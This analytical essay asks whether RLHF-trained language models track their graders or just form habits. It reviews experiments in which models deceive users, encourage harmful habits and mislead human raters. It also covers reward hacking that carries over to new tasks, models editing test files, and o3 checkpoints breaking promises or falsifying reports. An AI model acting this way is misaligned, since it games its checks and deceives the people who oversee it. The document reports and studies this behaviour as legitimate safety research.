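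More importantly, encoding a reward in this sense is different from holding a belief about it. The recovered reward describes the difference between the policy and a reference model. If we compared the same policy with a reference model that also averages 380 tokens, with the same spread, the recovered reward for length would be zero. The policy would be unchanged, so the reward per token can't be something it believes.

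The argument would also apply to models that never had a grader. If a developer fine-tuned a model to imitate Victorian novels, the formula would still yield a reward, one that favours whatever the novels have in common. It would even yield a reward for a model whose weights had changed at random, provided that the original and changed models both give every answer some probability. If having an implicit reward were enough to represent a grader, these models would represent graders that never existed.

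A belief also has consequences that an encoding lacks. Suppose the policy learns that its grader now prefers short answers, while its weights stay the same. If it keeps writing at length, the formula assigns its new answers the same positive value per token as before. If it shortens them enough, that value becomes negative. The formula can describe either outcome afterward but can't predict which will occur, so it leaves out the sensitivity to belief that is central to Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking.

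A better version of the argument looks at how the optimal policy chooses each token. If $s$ is the answer so far and $t$ a possible next token, then

$$\pi^*(t \mid x, s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t \mid x, s)\,\frac{V(x, s, t)}{V(x, s)}$$

where $V$ is the average of $\exp(R/\beta)$ over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the answer. An optimal policy therefore has to act as if it were forecasting its final score at every token. For a reward based on length, the forecast depends only on how long the answer is likely to become. A reward model with hundreds of quirks is another matter, and the simplest way to reproduce its forecasts might be to contain something like a copy of it.

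This version seems partly right. A policy that scores well against a complicated reward model probably evaluates possible continuations in some way, but it can do so without treating the evaluation as anyone's opinion. A cook whose customers always sent back bland food may come to find well-salted food better. Her recipes contain information about those customers' tastes, but she may keep using as much salt even after hearing that her new customers dislike salty food. Whether a policy would adjust in her place depends on how it uses evidence, which can't be determined from the optimum under one fixed grader.

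### Four positions on what training selects

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the best-known argument against expecting reward to become a trained agent's goal. He considers an agent that earns reward for putting rubbish away in a blue room. Early in training, the agent is unlikely to think about putting rubbish away because it leads to reward, just as it is unlikely to think about doing so because it leads to a blue wall, so the reward can't strengthen either thought.

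He separately answers the claim that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects for high reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as it selects for getting reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that pursue genetic fitness as such. Likewise, if a grader gives longer answers higher scores, selecting for high scores also selects for writing long answers.

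Turner's conclusion concerns only agents that value reward for its own sake and would reliably choose getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without the reward. A policy can track its grader without valuing reward this way, for instance if it seeks approval to avoid further modification. His argument also assumes that thoughts about reward are absent early in training, as in the first row of the toy table. In a 2025 note, Turner accepts that language models are different, because pretraining can give them such thoughts before reinforcement learning begins. He adds that RLHF may well reinforce those thoughts and that the question is empirical.

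The opposing argument is about capable models. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra imagines a company that uses human feedback to train a powerful model called Alex on many kinds of task. She expects Alex to understand its training and its raters' psychology very well, much as a literature student may know how a professor's politics affect the marking. Training would then push Alex towards "playing the training game", making its behaviour look as desirable as possible to the researchers while knowingly disregarding their intent whenever that increases reward.

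Cotra's argument depends on raters making mistakes. When raters hold a false belief, agreeing with them earns more reward than correcting them, and a model that watches for such opportunities will find more of them than one that is simply honest. The honest model can at best earn the same reward, and only if the training data contain no situation in which it could realise that dishonesty or manipulation would earn more. Cotra thinks that training would still be more likely to produce a model that plays the training game if the two tied, but she doesn't defend this and grants that the result would be unclear. She also expects simple fixes to change how a model plays the training game without removing the incentive to play it. For example, if the company hires more thoughtful raters, the incentive shifts to manipulating those raters.

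Length bias is a mistake of the kind Cotra describes, but a policy can exploit it without understanding it. A fixed habit of padding gets as much reward as a deliberate strategy, so length bias alone doesn't select for one over the other. Cotra's argument requires mistakes that vary between situations and that the policy can recognise. It also applies to models with far more insight into their training than the 7-billion-parameter policies in the early length experiments probably had.

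By the time a policy understands its raters, it may already have habits that get it most of the available reward. In the example with ten graders, a policy that has learned to write at length gains nothing on nine prompts out of ten from knowing the grader. Training still favours that knowledge, but only through the remaining one in ten.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) is mainly about models that perform well in training in order to gain power later, but it also takes a position between Turner's and Cotra's. Carlsmith agrees with Turner that reinforcement learning leaves open what goals, if any, a model acquires. But he thinks it natural to give special weight to goals close to reward, because they do lead to highly rewarded behaviour, particularly in a model that understands its situation. Developers can also expose goals that differ from reward. If a model has learned to pursue curiosity,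 they can train the tendency away by putting the model in a situation where curiosity isn't rewarded.

The same procedure would work on a crude habit of writing long answers. Developers could include many prompts on which short answers score higher, and a policy that always wrote long answers would lose reward on them. But training might not replace the habit with a goal close to reward. The policy could learn which prompts call for short answers and keep padding the rest. To remove this more selective habit, developers would need to know which cues trigger it, or test widely enough to find them.

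Carlsmith also distinguishes a reward-seeking model that tries to do whatever the grading process of 2023 would have rewarded, even in 2024, from one that tries to do whatever the current process rewards. He considers the second more likely, because once the process changes, further training works against a model that still aims at the old one. A policy still seeking its original grader's reward would keep writing long answers after learning that a new grader rewards short ones, so this test could not distinguish it from a policy with a fixed habit. To detect it, a researcher would have to change what the policy believes about the original grader.

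Mallen and Shlegeris's more abstract behavioural selection model concerns which patterns of thought lead to actions that make training keep those patterns. The follow-up post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* lists three prominent answers. Kludges pursue various proxies for reward. Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something closely tied to selection, such as reward. Schemers want to be selected as a means to long-term power. If one way of behaving does best in training, the ideal version of all three behaves that way.

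A reward-seeker and a kludge would behave differently in new situations. According to the post, a capable reward-seeker would look for creative new ways to score well as they became available, whereas a kludge tuned to its training tasks is unlikely to pursue strategies very different from those it met in training. A length habit in a kludge would lead to padded answers in deployment, which is a predictable nuisance. The post also concedes that its model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might be the main influence on AI systems' motivations.

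### Many biases and one model of the grader

Reward models overvalue more than length. They may also favour lists, bold text, a confident tone or flattery, by amounts that depend on the prompt. A policy with a separate habit for each of 20 biases, adjusted for five kinds of prompt, would need 100 rules. A policy that predicted what its grader would score highly and wrote that could replace them all with one general procedure, which would also handle new biases. Even if length bias alone would not lead training to produce a model of the grader, many biases together might make that model the simpler solution.

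Pretraining makes this more plausible, since it includes a great deal of text about human raters and what they like. Carlsmith expects that advanced models of every kind will need detailed concepts of things like reward and human values. If so, the policy has learned much of what it needs to represent a grader before RLHF starts, and RLHF only has to connect an existing concept to the policy's choices. In the toy policy, this is the case in which $g$ is already active and only $w$ has to grow.

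Gradient descent, however, makes small changes that each increase the reward, rather than comparing finished designs and picking the shortest. Simple habits, such as the lists and bold text in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, can increase the reward from the start. Once a policy has these habits, a general model of the grader adds only the reward that they miss. Working out the grader's preferences before each answer would also take some effort. Carlsmith argues that schemers have to do extra reasoning, which could harm their performance, though modeling a grader would probably take much less.

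The general solution also need not be a model of the grader. Most of the biases on the list favor features that a hurried reader might like, so a policy that predicted what the user would enjoy reading could reproduce nearly all of them. In ordinary RLHF, raters stand in for users, so predictions of what the user would enjoy seldom differ from predictions of what the grader would reward.

We should therefore expect a chat model trained against a single reward model to learn mostly habits, perhaps with a general sense of what readers like. The pressure to track graders should be greater when developers train one model on thousands of tasks, each with its own tests or rubric, and the tasks contain clues to how the scoring works. Separate habits then earn less of the available reward, and knowing what users want is less useful for earning the rest. Evidence that such a model tracks its graders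 would do little to explain why a chat model from 2023 padded its answers.

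## Experiments in which the grader or the task changes

It is hard to tell whether a policy represents its grader if it has only ever faced one. In several experiments from 2024, researchers trained the policy on users who reward different things, replaced the reward model after training, or moved the policy to tasks on which it had never earned a reward. These experiments mostly concern flattery and deception, not length, but the same three explanations apply.

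### Users who reward different things

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chat models on ratings from simulated users instead of hired annotators. Because the user was also the grader, the conversation contained information about who would score the answer.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote tens of thousands of opening situations. In most settings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the user and rated the policy's messages from 1 to 10. The policy, another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained in each round on the best-rated sixteenth of its conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. It used a version of Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs of answers.

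When every user gave feedback that the policy could exploit, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The policy encouraged people with addictions to give in to them, and agreed with political views no matter how extreme. In another setting, a booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error, so the policy learned to claim the booking had succeeded. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

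In the main experiment, most users of a therapy chatbot gave good ratings to sound advice, but a minority, whom Williams and colleagues call gameable, gave good ratings when it encouraged their harmful habits. The policy received notes on each user's character, which described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to advise everyone else appropriately. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

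It is a little surprising that 2% was enough, because in the earlier example with ten graders, recognising the grader raises the average reward by at most the minority's share, which would be very small here. The training method may have amplified this small gain. If the researchers ranked conversations with both kinds of user together, and those with gameable users all ranked highest, 2% of the conversations would have supplied about a third of the good examples (2% out of 6.25%).

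The users were language models following prompts, and Williams and colleagues don't claim that the models' ratings represent those of real people in general. But the experiment shows that a policy can learn to treat graders differently when they reward different things and the prompt lets the policy tell them apart.

### Cues or beliefs about the user

The word "gullible" makes it hard to tell whether this is a cue-dependent habit or grader-tracking, because a model could work out from the description alone what such a user would reward. Williams and colleagues therefore made half of the users gameable and varied the information that distinguished them from the other users.

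| What distinguished gameable users from the others | Result |
|---|---|
| Favourite colour in the notes (red or blue) | The policy learned to target gameable users, and did so faster than with the description "gullible" |
| No notes, but clear differences in the user's first message | The policy again learned faster than with the description |
| No notes, and only subtle differences in the first message | The policy struggled to tell users apart in one turn but had no trouble with two |
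| Nothing at the start, so only the user's replies could differ | 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of the others |

The colour result suggests that the policy learned a habit. Liking red is unrelated to wanting encouragement to gamble, so the policy must have learned the connection from the ratings rather than from general knowledge of people. If it had been reasoning from descriptions to likely ratings, "gullible" should have been the more useful clue. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word may instead have made the model more cautious, so that it tried harmful answers less often and took longer to learn that they earned high ratings. They also compare the trained behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden response set off by a particular trigger.

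The policy could have turned the association into a belief, such as "people who like red want encouragement", and acted on that. But a rule that goes straight from red to encouragement would earn the same ratings.

The last row is the best evidence for something more flexible. Because the starting points were identical, the policy had to use the user's reply to its first message, and it adjusted within the conversation while its weights stayed fixed. A rule such as "go further if the user welcomes encouragement" could still produce this result. But the policy never saw the same opening situation twice, so the rule would have to work for many wordings. The more varied the cues it covers, the less it differs in practice from a belief about what the user wants.

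Conflicting evidence would better distinguish a policy that follows the colour from one that represents what the user would reward. Suppose a user likes red, but her messages make it clear that she resents false encouragement. The first policy would encourage her anyway, whereas the second should not. Even then, the second policy might be tracking her as a user and not as a grader, because in these experiments she is both.

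Williams and colleagues also gave one trained policy a private scratchpad and told it to keep asking why it wanted to achieve its goals. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when the researchers wrote situations that made this very hard. In one case it planned to support a user's drug use partly because it needed to "validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". The apparent strategy there is to keep a patient, not to earn a rating. The policy had not used a scratchpad in training, and written reasoning may not match what produces an answer, so these passages can't settle whether the policy models its evaluator.

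On the whole, a habit triggered by a cue is enough to account for the targeting. This habit is more complex than writing more whenever a prompt contains "explain", and a developer would find it just as hard to notice if the cue were rare.

### From a training reward to human raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained policies with PPO against automatic rewards, then changed the grader by asking people to judge the answers.

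In one task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. One reward model for this task was trained on human judgements of such arguments, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the other task, the policy wrote a program, and the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest available tests. Raters had three minutes to judge an argument and ten to judge a program. They could consult the passage or run the program on their own tests, and they earned more for correct judgements.

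In all three settings, raters approved of the trained policy's answers more often than the original model's, although they were barely more likely to be correct. The table shows the changes. The last row covers only questions that both models got wrong, so changes in accuracy don't affect it.

| Measure | Questions, reward from judged arguments | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
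|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Share of raters' judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Carelessness doesn't explain the additional errors. Raters used the full three minutes on the arguments from both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540). Most individual raters also got worse, including nine of the ten who judged programs, though that sample is small and the result was barely significant (p = 0.049).

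Wen and colleagues also trained policies using actual correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose much less than under the ordinary rewards. Flaws in the ordinary rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seem to have caused most of the damage.

#### Why a better exploit need not involve a model of the raters

In a sense the exploit transferred to a new grader, but nothing indicates that the policy adapted to that grader. The policy wrote its answers without any information about the raters, and the answers misled them because the raters shared weaknesses with the training reward. The result therefore does not show that the policy had learned how to fool people, although Wen and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to predict the tests that raters would write.

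For the programming task, Wen and colleagues designed the training reward to imitate human raters, who had written about 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward's correlation with a rater's verdict was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two raters, so a policy that learned to satisfy the reward would mostly satisfy the raters too.

A program that is supposed to recognise prime numbers might only check whether 2, 3, 5 or 7 divides the input. If it accepts those four primes themselves, it gives the right answer for every number from 2 to 120 and first fails at 121, which is 11 × 11. A reward based on two small inputs would reinforce it, and a rater who tried 7, 12, 49 and 97 would approve it. Both graders test only small numbers, and the policy can produce a program that exploits this without representing either grader.

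The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made raters rely more on their own tests. The training reward came from running the programs, so no person or reward model ever gave the policy a higher score for confusing a reader. The loss of readability was probably a by-product of training for something else rather than concealment. The policy could in principle have used what it knew about people from pretraining, but it was not rewarded for doing so.

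The arguments about passages are a less clear case. The trained policy invented more convincing evidence, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The reward models had learned from human judgements, so the policy might have found persuasive arguments by considering what a reader would believe. It might equally have learned to write in a consistent, well-referenced style, which persuades people whether or not the conclusion is true, and the approval figures would be the same either way.

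Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. A similar probe had detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them when a trigger appeared. Wen and colleagues' probe did no better than chance on the policy from ordinary RLHF. This is consistent with a policy that doesn't represent its wrong answers as deceptive, but the probe may also have measured the wrong signal.

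### New tasks with their own flaws

A policy's exploits should carry over to new tasks if it has learned to work out how its answers will be scored, but mostly should not if it has learned separate habits for separate tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*. They define reward hacking as scoring well on the training reward while doing badly by the developers' intended standard.

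The model was trained on four kinds of question with flawed rewards. In one, it earned a point for agreeing with the user's opinion, and in another, for agreeing with the user's mistaken belief about a fact. In the third, it earned a point for telling people what they believed about an event they hadn't fully seen. The fourth listed how many points the grader would award for each answer, and the correct answer did not necessarily earn the most.

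The test tasks offered other exploits. The model could choose an unethical action that would win approval or earn a reward. In a programming problem where one of the listed tests was wrong, it could prefer a program that only returned the tests' expected outputs to one that solved the problem. In the last task, it sorted a person's emails and could hide a complaint about its own conduct.

In each of 15 training rounds, the model wrote five answers to each prompt and then learned to imitate the best-scoring one. Before answering, it could reason in a scratchpad that the grader didn't see. After training, it exploited the four test tasks 2.6 times as often on average as before. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point for the emails to 19 for the choice of program.

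Fine-tuning of any kind can cause part of such a rise. In a second set of experiments, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had the model imitate answers written by GPT-4, either by fine-tuning or by placing 20 examples in the prompt. Some of the GPT-4 answers exploited the rewards and others were honest and harmless. In most settings, even the harmless examples made the model exploit held-out tasks more often. Compared with the higher of the two baselines (harmless examples or none), examples of exploitation increased the rate by a factor of 1.3 to 2.0. This is the fairer estimate of how much exploitation transfers, although the model was imitating answers, not optimising a reward.

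#### A general tendency or attention to the grader

After the 15 rounds of training, the model's scratchpad more often discussed what the user believed and how its answer would be evaluated. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that training on several flawed tasks strengthens the kinds of reasoning that are rewarded in all of them, and that the model then applies this reasoning to new tasks. This resembles the argument for grader-tracking, in which one general procedure replaces many separate habits.

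However, several of the prompts describe the grading. The programming prompt says that only the listed tests count, and in one published example the model picks the bad program because "the task states" this. A model that treats that sentence as an instruction would make the same choice. The programming task also had the largest increase. The email task had the smallest, and its prompt doesn't mention a score, so the model has to work out that hiding the complaint would help it. Two tasks can't establish a pattern, but we would expect this order if much of the transfer depended on what the prompts stated.

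A reader raised a related problem in the comments on *reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*. In one example, the model writes that a researcher's "most likely response" is to agree with a claim, and then agrees with it. The model may have been predicting how the researcher would answer rather than which answer would please her. Nishimura-Gasparian replied that this was possible, but that in other examples the model distinguishes the user's view from the answer it should give.

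The tasks without flaws are perhaps more informative. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues made versions of five tasks in which the best-scoring action was also the honest or harmless one. A policy that tracks its grader should do well on these too, because it would choose whatever earns the reward. But when they fine-tuned a model on 500 of its own sycophantic answers, it exploited most of the flawed tasks more often and scored lower on the flawless ones than either the original model or one trained on unselected answers. It seems to have learned a general tendency towards agreeable or dubious choices, which raises its score only when the grader rewards them.

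Williams and colleagues found similar transfer. A policy that had learned to talk users into harmful actions also lied about failed bookings, although it had not been trained on bookings. Both behaviours avoid disappointing the user, so a general tendency to please could explain the transfer even if the policy did not estimate how a new grader would score its answer.

Exploiting a flaw in the reward is different from reward tampering, in which a model changes the process that computes the reward. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024) that tested whether models progress from sycophancy to tampering. Tampering appeared only very rarely, even with a carefully constructed sequence of training tasks. Wen and colleagues add that the rewards were deliberately flawed to lead the model towards known kinds of misbehaviour. The experiment is therefore evidence about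 whether such a progression is possible, and much weaker evidence about how often ordinary RLHF would produce one. A later project, *School of Reward Hacks*, reports that models fine-tuned on harmless exploits came to prefer less knowledgeable graders.

Most of these policies are small or old by the standards of 2026. Nishimura-Gasparian managed to run only one of the experiments on GPT-4, with examples in the prompt, and the results looked similar to those for GPT-3.5. He remained very uncertain how much this kind of transfer matters in practice, and said he would lower his estimate considerably if transfer were weaker in larger models.

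### Applying the same tests to length

As Williams and colleagues point out, a policy usually has no information about the hired annotator who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators show on average, such as length bias. The exception is annotators who chat with the model themselves, because their messages contain information about them. For instance, people who write one-line questions might tend to prefer short replies. A reward model that reads the whole conversation could learn this. A policy trained against it could then learn to match the length of its answers to that of the user's messages, though this would still be a cue-dependent habit.

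The colour experiment suggests a way to test for more than that. Developers could simulate two groups of users who ask the same questions, where one group rates long answers higher and the other rates short ones higher. In the notes, the first group would like red and the second would like blue. A fixed length habit would suit only one group, so training should produce a policy that writes more for users who like red.

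The researchers would then introduce new users whose colour preference conflicts with other evidence about the answer length they like. The notes might say that a user likes red but show that she gave low ratings to several long answers on unrelated subjects. A policy with a cue-dependent habit would still write her a long answer, while one that tracks what she rewards should write a short one. Past ratings are better evidence to include than a statement that she likes brevity, because the policy could just obey the statement.

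A short answer would not show whether the policy was tracking her as a grader or as a user, unless the policy believed someone with different tastes was scoring the answer.

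## Experiments that change what a model believes its grader rewards

An experiment that separates pleasing a user from pleasing a grader has to make the policy believe that the two have different preferences. Højmark and colleagues did this by fine-tuning two copies of a model on opposite accounts of what the grader and another party prefer, then giving both copies the same tasks.

### How contrastive belief fine-tuning works

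These experiments use synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on articles, memos, transcripts and similar texts that a language model has written as if some claim were true. The claims are false and often odd, for example that OpenAI's leadership insists on one kind of quotation mark. If researchers put such a claim in the prompt, a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise it as a test. After fine-tuning, the model has to recall the claim because the prompt doesn't mention it.

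Højmark and colleagues picked three Python style choices that don't affect whether a program is correct: building a list with a comprehension (a single expression) or a loop, using double or single quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail. The grader in the documents is an automated system that scores code during training. The other parties, which the researchers call authorities, are OpenAI's leadership, developers who use language models, and a fictional EU law that the researchers expected to matter little.

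A language model wrote about 4,600 documents, or roughly 10 million tokens, for each combination of authority and preference. One copy of the model being tested then trained on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other trained on the reverse. The documents describe only what each authority prefers. If they had described AI systems that write comprehensions, the model might have imitated those systems.

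The difference between the two copies is what Højmark and colleagues call the grader gap:

$$\text{grader gap} = \mathrm{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is a feature of the output, such as comprehensions, and $\neg f$ is its opposite. $G_f$ means the copy has learned that the grader prefers $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means it has learned that the other authority prefers $\neg f$.

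If the copy whose grader prefers comprehensions uses them in 70% of its programs, and the copy whose grader prefers loops uses them in 40%, the grader gap is 30 percentage points. A model that followed users' preferences over the grader's would have a negative gap, and a model that chose its style purely out of habit would have a gap of zero.

A rate near 0% or 100% can move only slightly closer to that limit, so most of the results use log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of the rate $p$. In the example, the log-odds are 0.85 and −0.41, a gap of 1.25. Rates of 98% and 90% differ by only 8 percentage points, but their log-odds differ by 1.69.

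### Why a single belief is not enough

A simpler experiment would teach the model only that its grader prefers comprehensions. The result would be ambiguous if the model inferred that users want them too, and Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of belief transfer in preliminary tests. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it about a fictional EU regulation favouring comprehensions. The model reasoned that leadership must want its code to comply, and wrote comprehensions. Models like this one shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the test couldn't show which authority each model was trying to please.

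We can illustrate the problem numerically with the toy policy from the theory section. Let its log-odds of using a comprehension be $h + wg + ud$. As before, $h$ is the policy's habit, $g$ is its belief about the grader, and $w$ is the weight on that belief, but all three now concern comprehensions instead of long answers. The new terms are $d$, the same kind of belief about users, and $u$, its weight.

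Suppose a policy's responses depend only on its beliefs about what users prefer, so $w = 0$ and $u = 1$. If training teaches its two copies only about the grader, but also shifts their beliefs about users 80% as far in the same direction, the copies differ by $2(w + 0.8u) = 1.6$. A researcher would measure a large grader gap even though the policy ignores its grader. If each copy is instead taught that the grader and users have opposite preferences, the copies differ by $2(w - u) = -2$, which correctly shows that the policy follows its beliefs about users rather than the grader.

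The gap depends on $w - u$, so it measures only whether the grader has more influence than the other authority. A policy that gives both equal weight has a gap of zero, even though it tracks its grader. The gap comes closer to measuring $w$ alone when the policy largely ignores the other authority, as it was meant to ignore EU law.

### Testing the method on models with known tendencies

Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority. On 100 short Python exercises, every version's gaps favoured the authority it was trained to please. For the version trained to please its grader, for instance, the gap between the grader and users on comprehensions was 81 points, with each rate based on at least 280 answers.

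The version trained to please users did less well, still leaning slightly towards the grader on three other coding tests. The researchers attribute this to the original gpt-oss-120b, which already favoured the grader, and they found that training had moved the gap towards users on all four tests. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means that the sign of a single gap can mislead, so a change in the gap between two versions of the same model is better evidence.

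They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks. The reward depended only on whether a program passed its tests, and both models had learned to edit the test files. The table shows grader gaps on comprehensions in percentage points.

| Model | Opposing authority | Original model | After reward-hacking training |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Users | 29 | 83 |
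| gpt-oss-120b | Average of all three | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Users | 0 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Average of all three | 2 | 15 |

Each rate comes from about 1,000 answers, so sampling error can explain at most about four points of any one gap. The measurements agree with Redwood's independent impression that its gpt-oss model had developed a stronger tendency to reward hack than its Kimi model.

The documents never mention editing test files. A narrow habit of editing them would not explain why a model became more responsive to its grader's preferences about loops, so reward-hacking training seems to have changed how the gpt-oss model responds to graders in general. This is the most direct evidence so far for the view that training on an exploitable grader can produce grader-tracking. But these models could open and change the files that scored them, whereas a chat policy trained with RLHF never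 has access to its reward model.

### Coding style and honesty during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to a large production reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They took four checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages) and fine-tuned 36 models from each, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three features and two directions. They ran these models on 14 coding tests and calculated each test's gap for a pair of authorities from about 1,800 programs.

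The average gap in favour of the grader rose between the early and late checkpoints against every opposing authority. Gaps between the other authorities stayed much closer to zero. The table gives the estimated probability that each average gap increased.

| Pair of authorities | Probability that the gap increased |
|---|---|
| Grader and users | 1.000 |
| Grader and leadership | 1.000 |
| Grader and EU law | 1.000 |
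| Users and leadership | 0.623 |
| Users and EU law | 0.980 |
| Leadership and EU law | 0.835 |

The value of 0.980 for users and EU law suggests that the gap between them also grew, though by much less than the grader's. The increase in the grader's influence varied between tests. It was clear against all three opponents on the short exercises, but on a test that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably shrank (the probability of an increase was 0.171).

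These probabilities allow for sampling error but not for differences between training runs. Each rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy, and all 14 tests use the same copies, so an unusual copy could affect every test. When the researchers repeated one setting five times, using a smaller model and an earlier version of the method, the final rates were within 4 percentage points of one another. But any two of the five training sets shared more than 80% of their documents, so fully independent runs would probably vary more.

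Another test concerned honesty, which has more at stake than coding style. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The model then had to promise a supervisor never to use a restricted tool, and was given a programming task that it could complete only with that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

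| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts and has a sampling error of 3 to 6 points, so the difference between the checkpoints is far too large to be due to chance. The pattern was the same in a second test, where the model could avoid a bad outcome by falsifying a regulatory report.

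Before any document training, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time. Learning that the grader rewarded completion changed this rate little, while learning that it rewarded honesty cut the rate to 9%. We would expect this if the checkpoint already assumed that its grader rewarded completion. The 9% is as troubling as the 87%, because that copy usually kept its promises even though its documents said that leadership wanted the task finished, and someone who saw only that copy would have thought it honest.

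The early checkpoint is harder to interpret. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its starting rate, perhaps because so much text about honesty made honesty more salient. Subtracting one copy's rate from the other's removes this effect only if it is equally strong in both copies.

### Objections to the o3 result

Later checkpoints may be better at using what they learned from the documents. Højmark and colleagues found that, in the longest fifth of reasoning traces on ten of the tests, the share mentioning the documents' claims rose from about 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one. But recall did not improve steadily when the checkpoints were questioned directly. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the grader's gaps still grew, with probabilities of at least 0.997. However, this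 filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten tests, so the comparison rests on a small and unusual sample.

A more serious problem is that, in their reasoning traces, the models mention the grader's preferences often but hardly mention those of users, leadership or EU law. The contrast is supposed to force a choice between two parties, but a model that recalls only the grader's preference may not notice a conflict. It might also assume that users agree with the grader, which would make belief transfer a possible explanation again. The models could name the other authority's preference when asked, however, and thinking mainly of the grader may itself be a form of grader-tracking. Still, the coding results are better evidence that beliefs about the grader influence the model than that the model knowingly overrides its users.

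Some of the documents may also be more believable than others, since a grader that checks quotation marks is more plausible than a chief executive who cares about them. This could explain a gap that grows during training only if the difference in plausibility grows too. To test for this, the researchers asked the early and late checkpoints to rate 300 documents per authority for realism on a scale from 1 to 20. The late checkpoint's ratings were 0.2 to 0.9 points lower, and the drop was roughly similar for all authorities. The researchers consider this weak evidence, since a model's rating of a document in its prompt may not reflect how much it believes the document after training on it.

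Another possibility is that graders are more closely related to programming than users or executives are, so a model that thinks more about code also thinks more about graders. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by pitting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is even more closely related to programming, but they have not done so. They note that the gap also grew on tests that had little resemblance to routine programming, although all of these still required some code.

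They also tried stating the preferences in the prompt. Both checkpoints then leaned towards the grader, but the late one no more than the early one. They explain this by saying that models recognise the stated conflict as a test, and that the late checkpoint is generally worse at following instructions in prompts. Both points are plausible. However, one reason they distrust the prompt method is that it doesn't show the increase they expected and found with fine-tuning. The disagreement between the methods is therefore some reason to be cautious about the trend.

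The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so they are limited evidence about released models. Safety training might teach a model to put its developer's wishes first, but we can't assume it removes the grader's influence, because gpt-oss-120b is a released model and had a 33-point gap before Redwood's training.

Readers asked whether implanting facts works only because no developer has yet trained a model to resist it. One of the researchers agreed that the lack of such training helps, and thought that today's models could learn to detect implanted facts. In a scan of about 80,000 answers, the team found only one in which a model considered that the implanted information might be misleading, though models could also have doubts that they don't write down.

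### Teaching a model about reward-model biases

The o3 experiments concern code and honesty. An experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* is closer to length bias. They first trained a model on synthetic documents describing a set of biases in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those biases. The model also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents.

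Training never rewarded the held-out behaviours, so it could not have produced them by strengthening a separate habit for each. The model must have learned something that connects believing that reward models favour a behaviour with a tendency to produce it. If length had been one of the held-out biases, longer answers from this model would have been evidence of grader-tracking, because training would never have rewarded length.

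But the researchers built in most of what this result required, because they wanted to create a model with a hidden objective that others could practise finding. In terms of the toy policy, the documents supplied the belief $g$, and training on some of the biases increased its weight $w$. Ordinary RLHF does neither on purpose. The held-out result is therefore good evidence that a policy which knows its reward model's biases can learn a general tendency to exploit them from a limited number of examples. We can't infer from it how often policies acquire such knowledge or use it.

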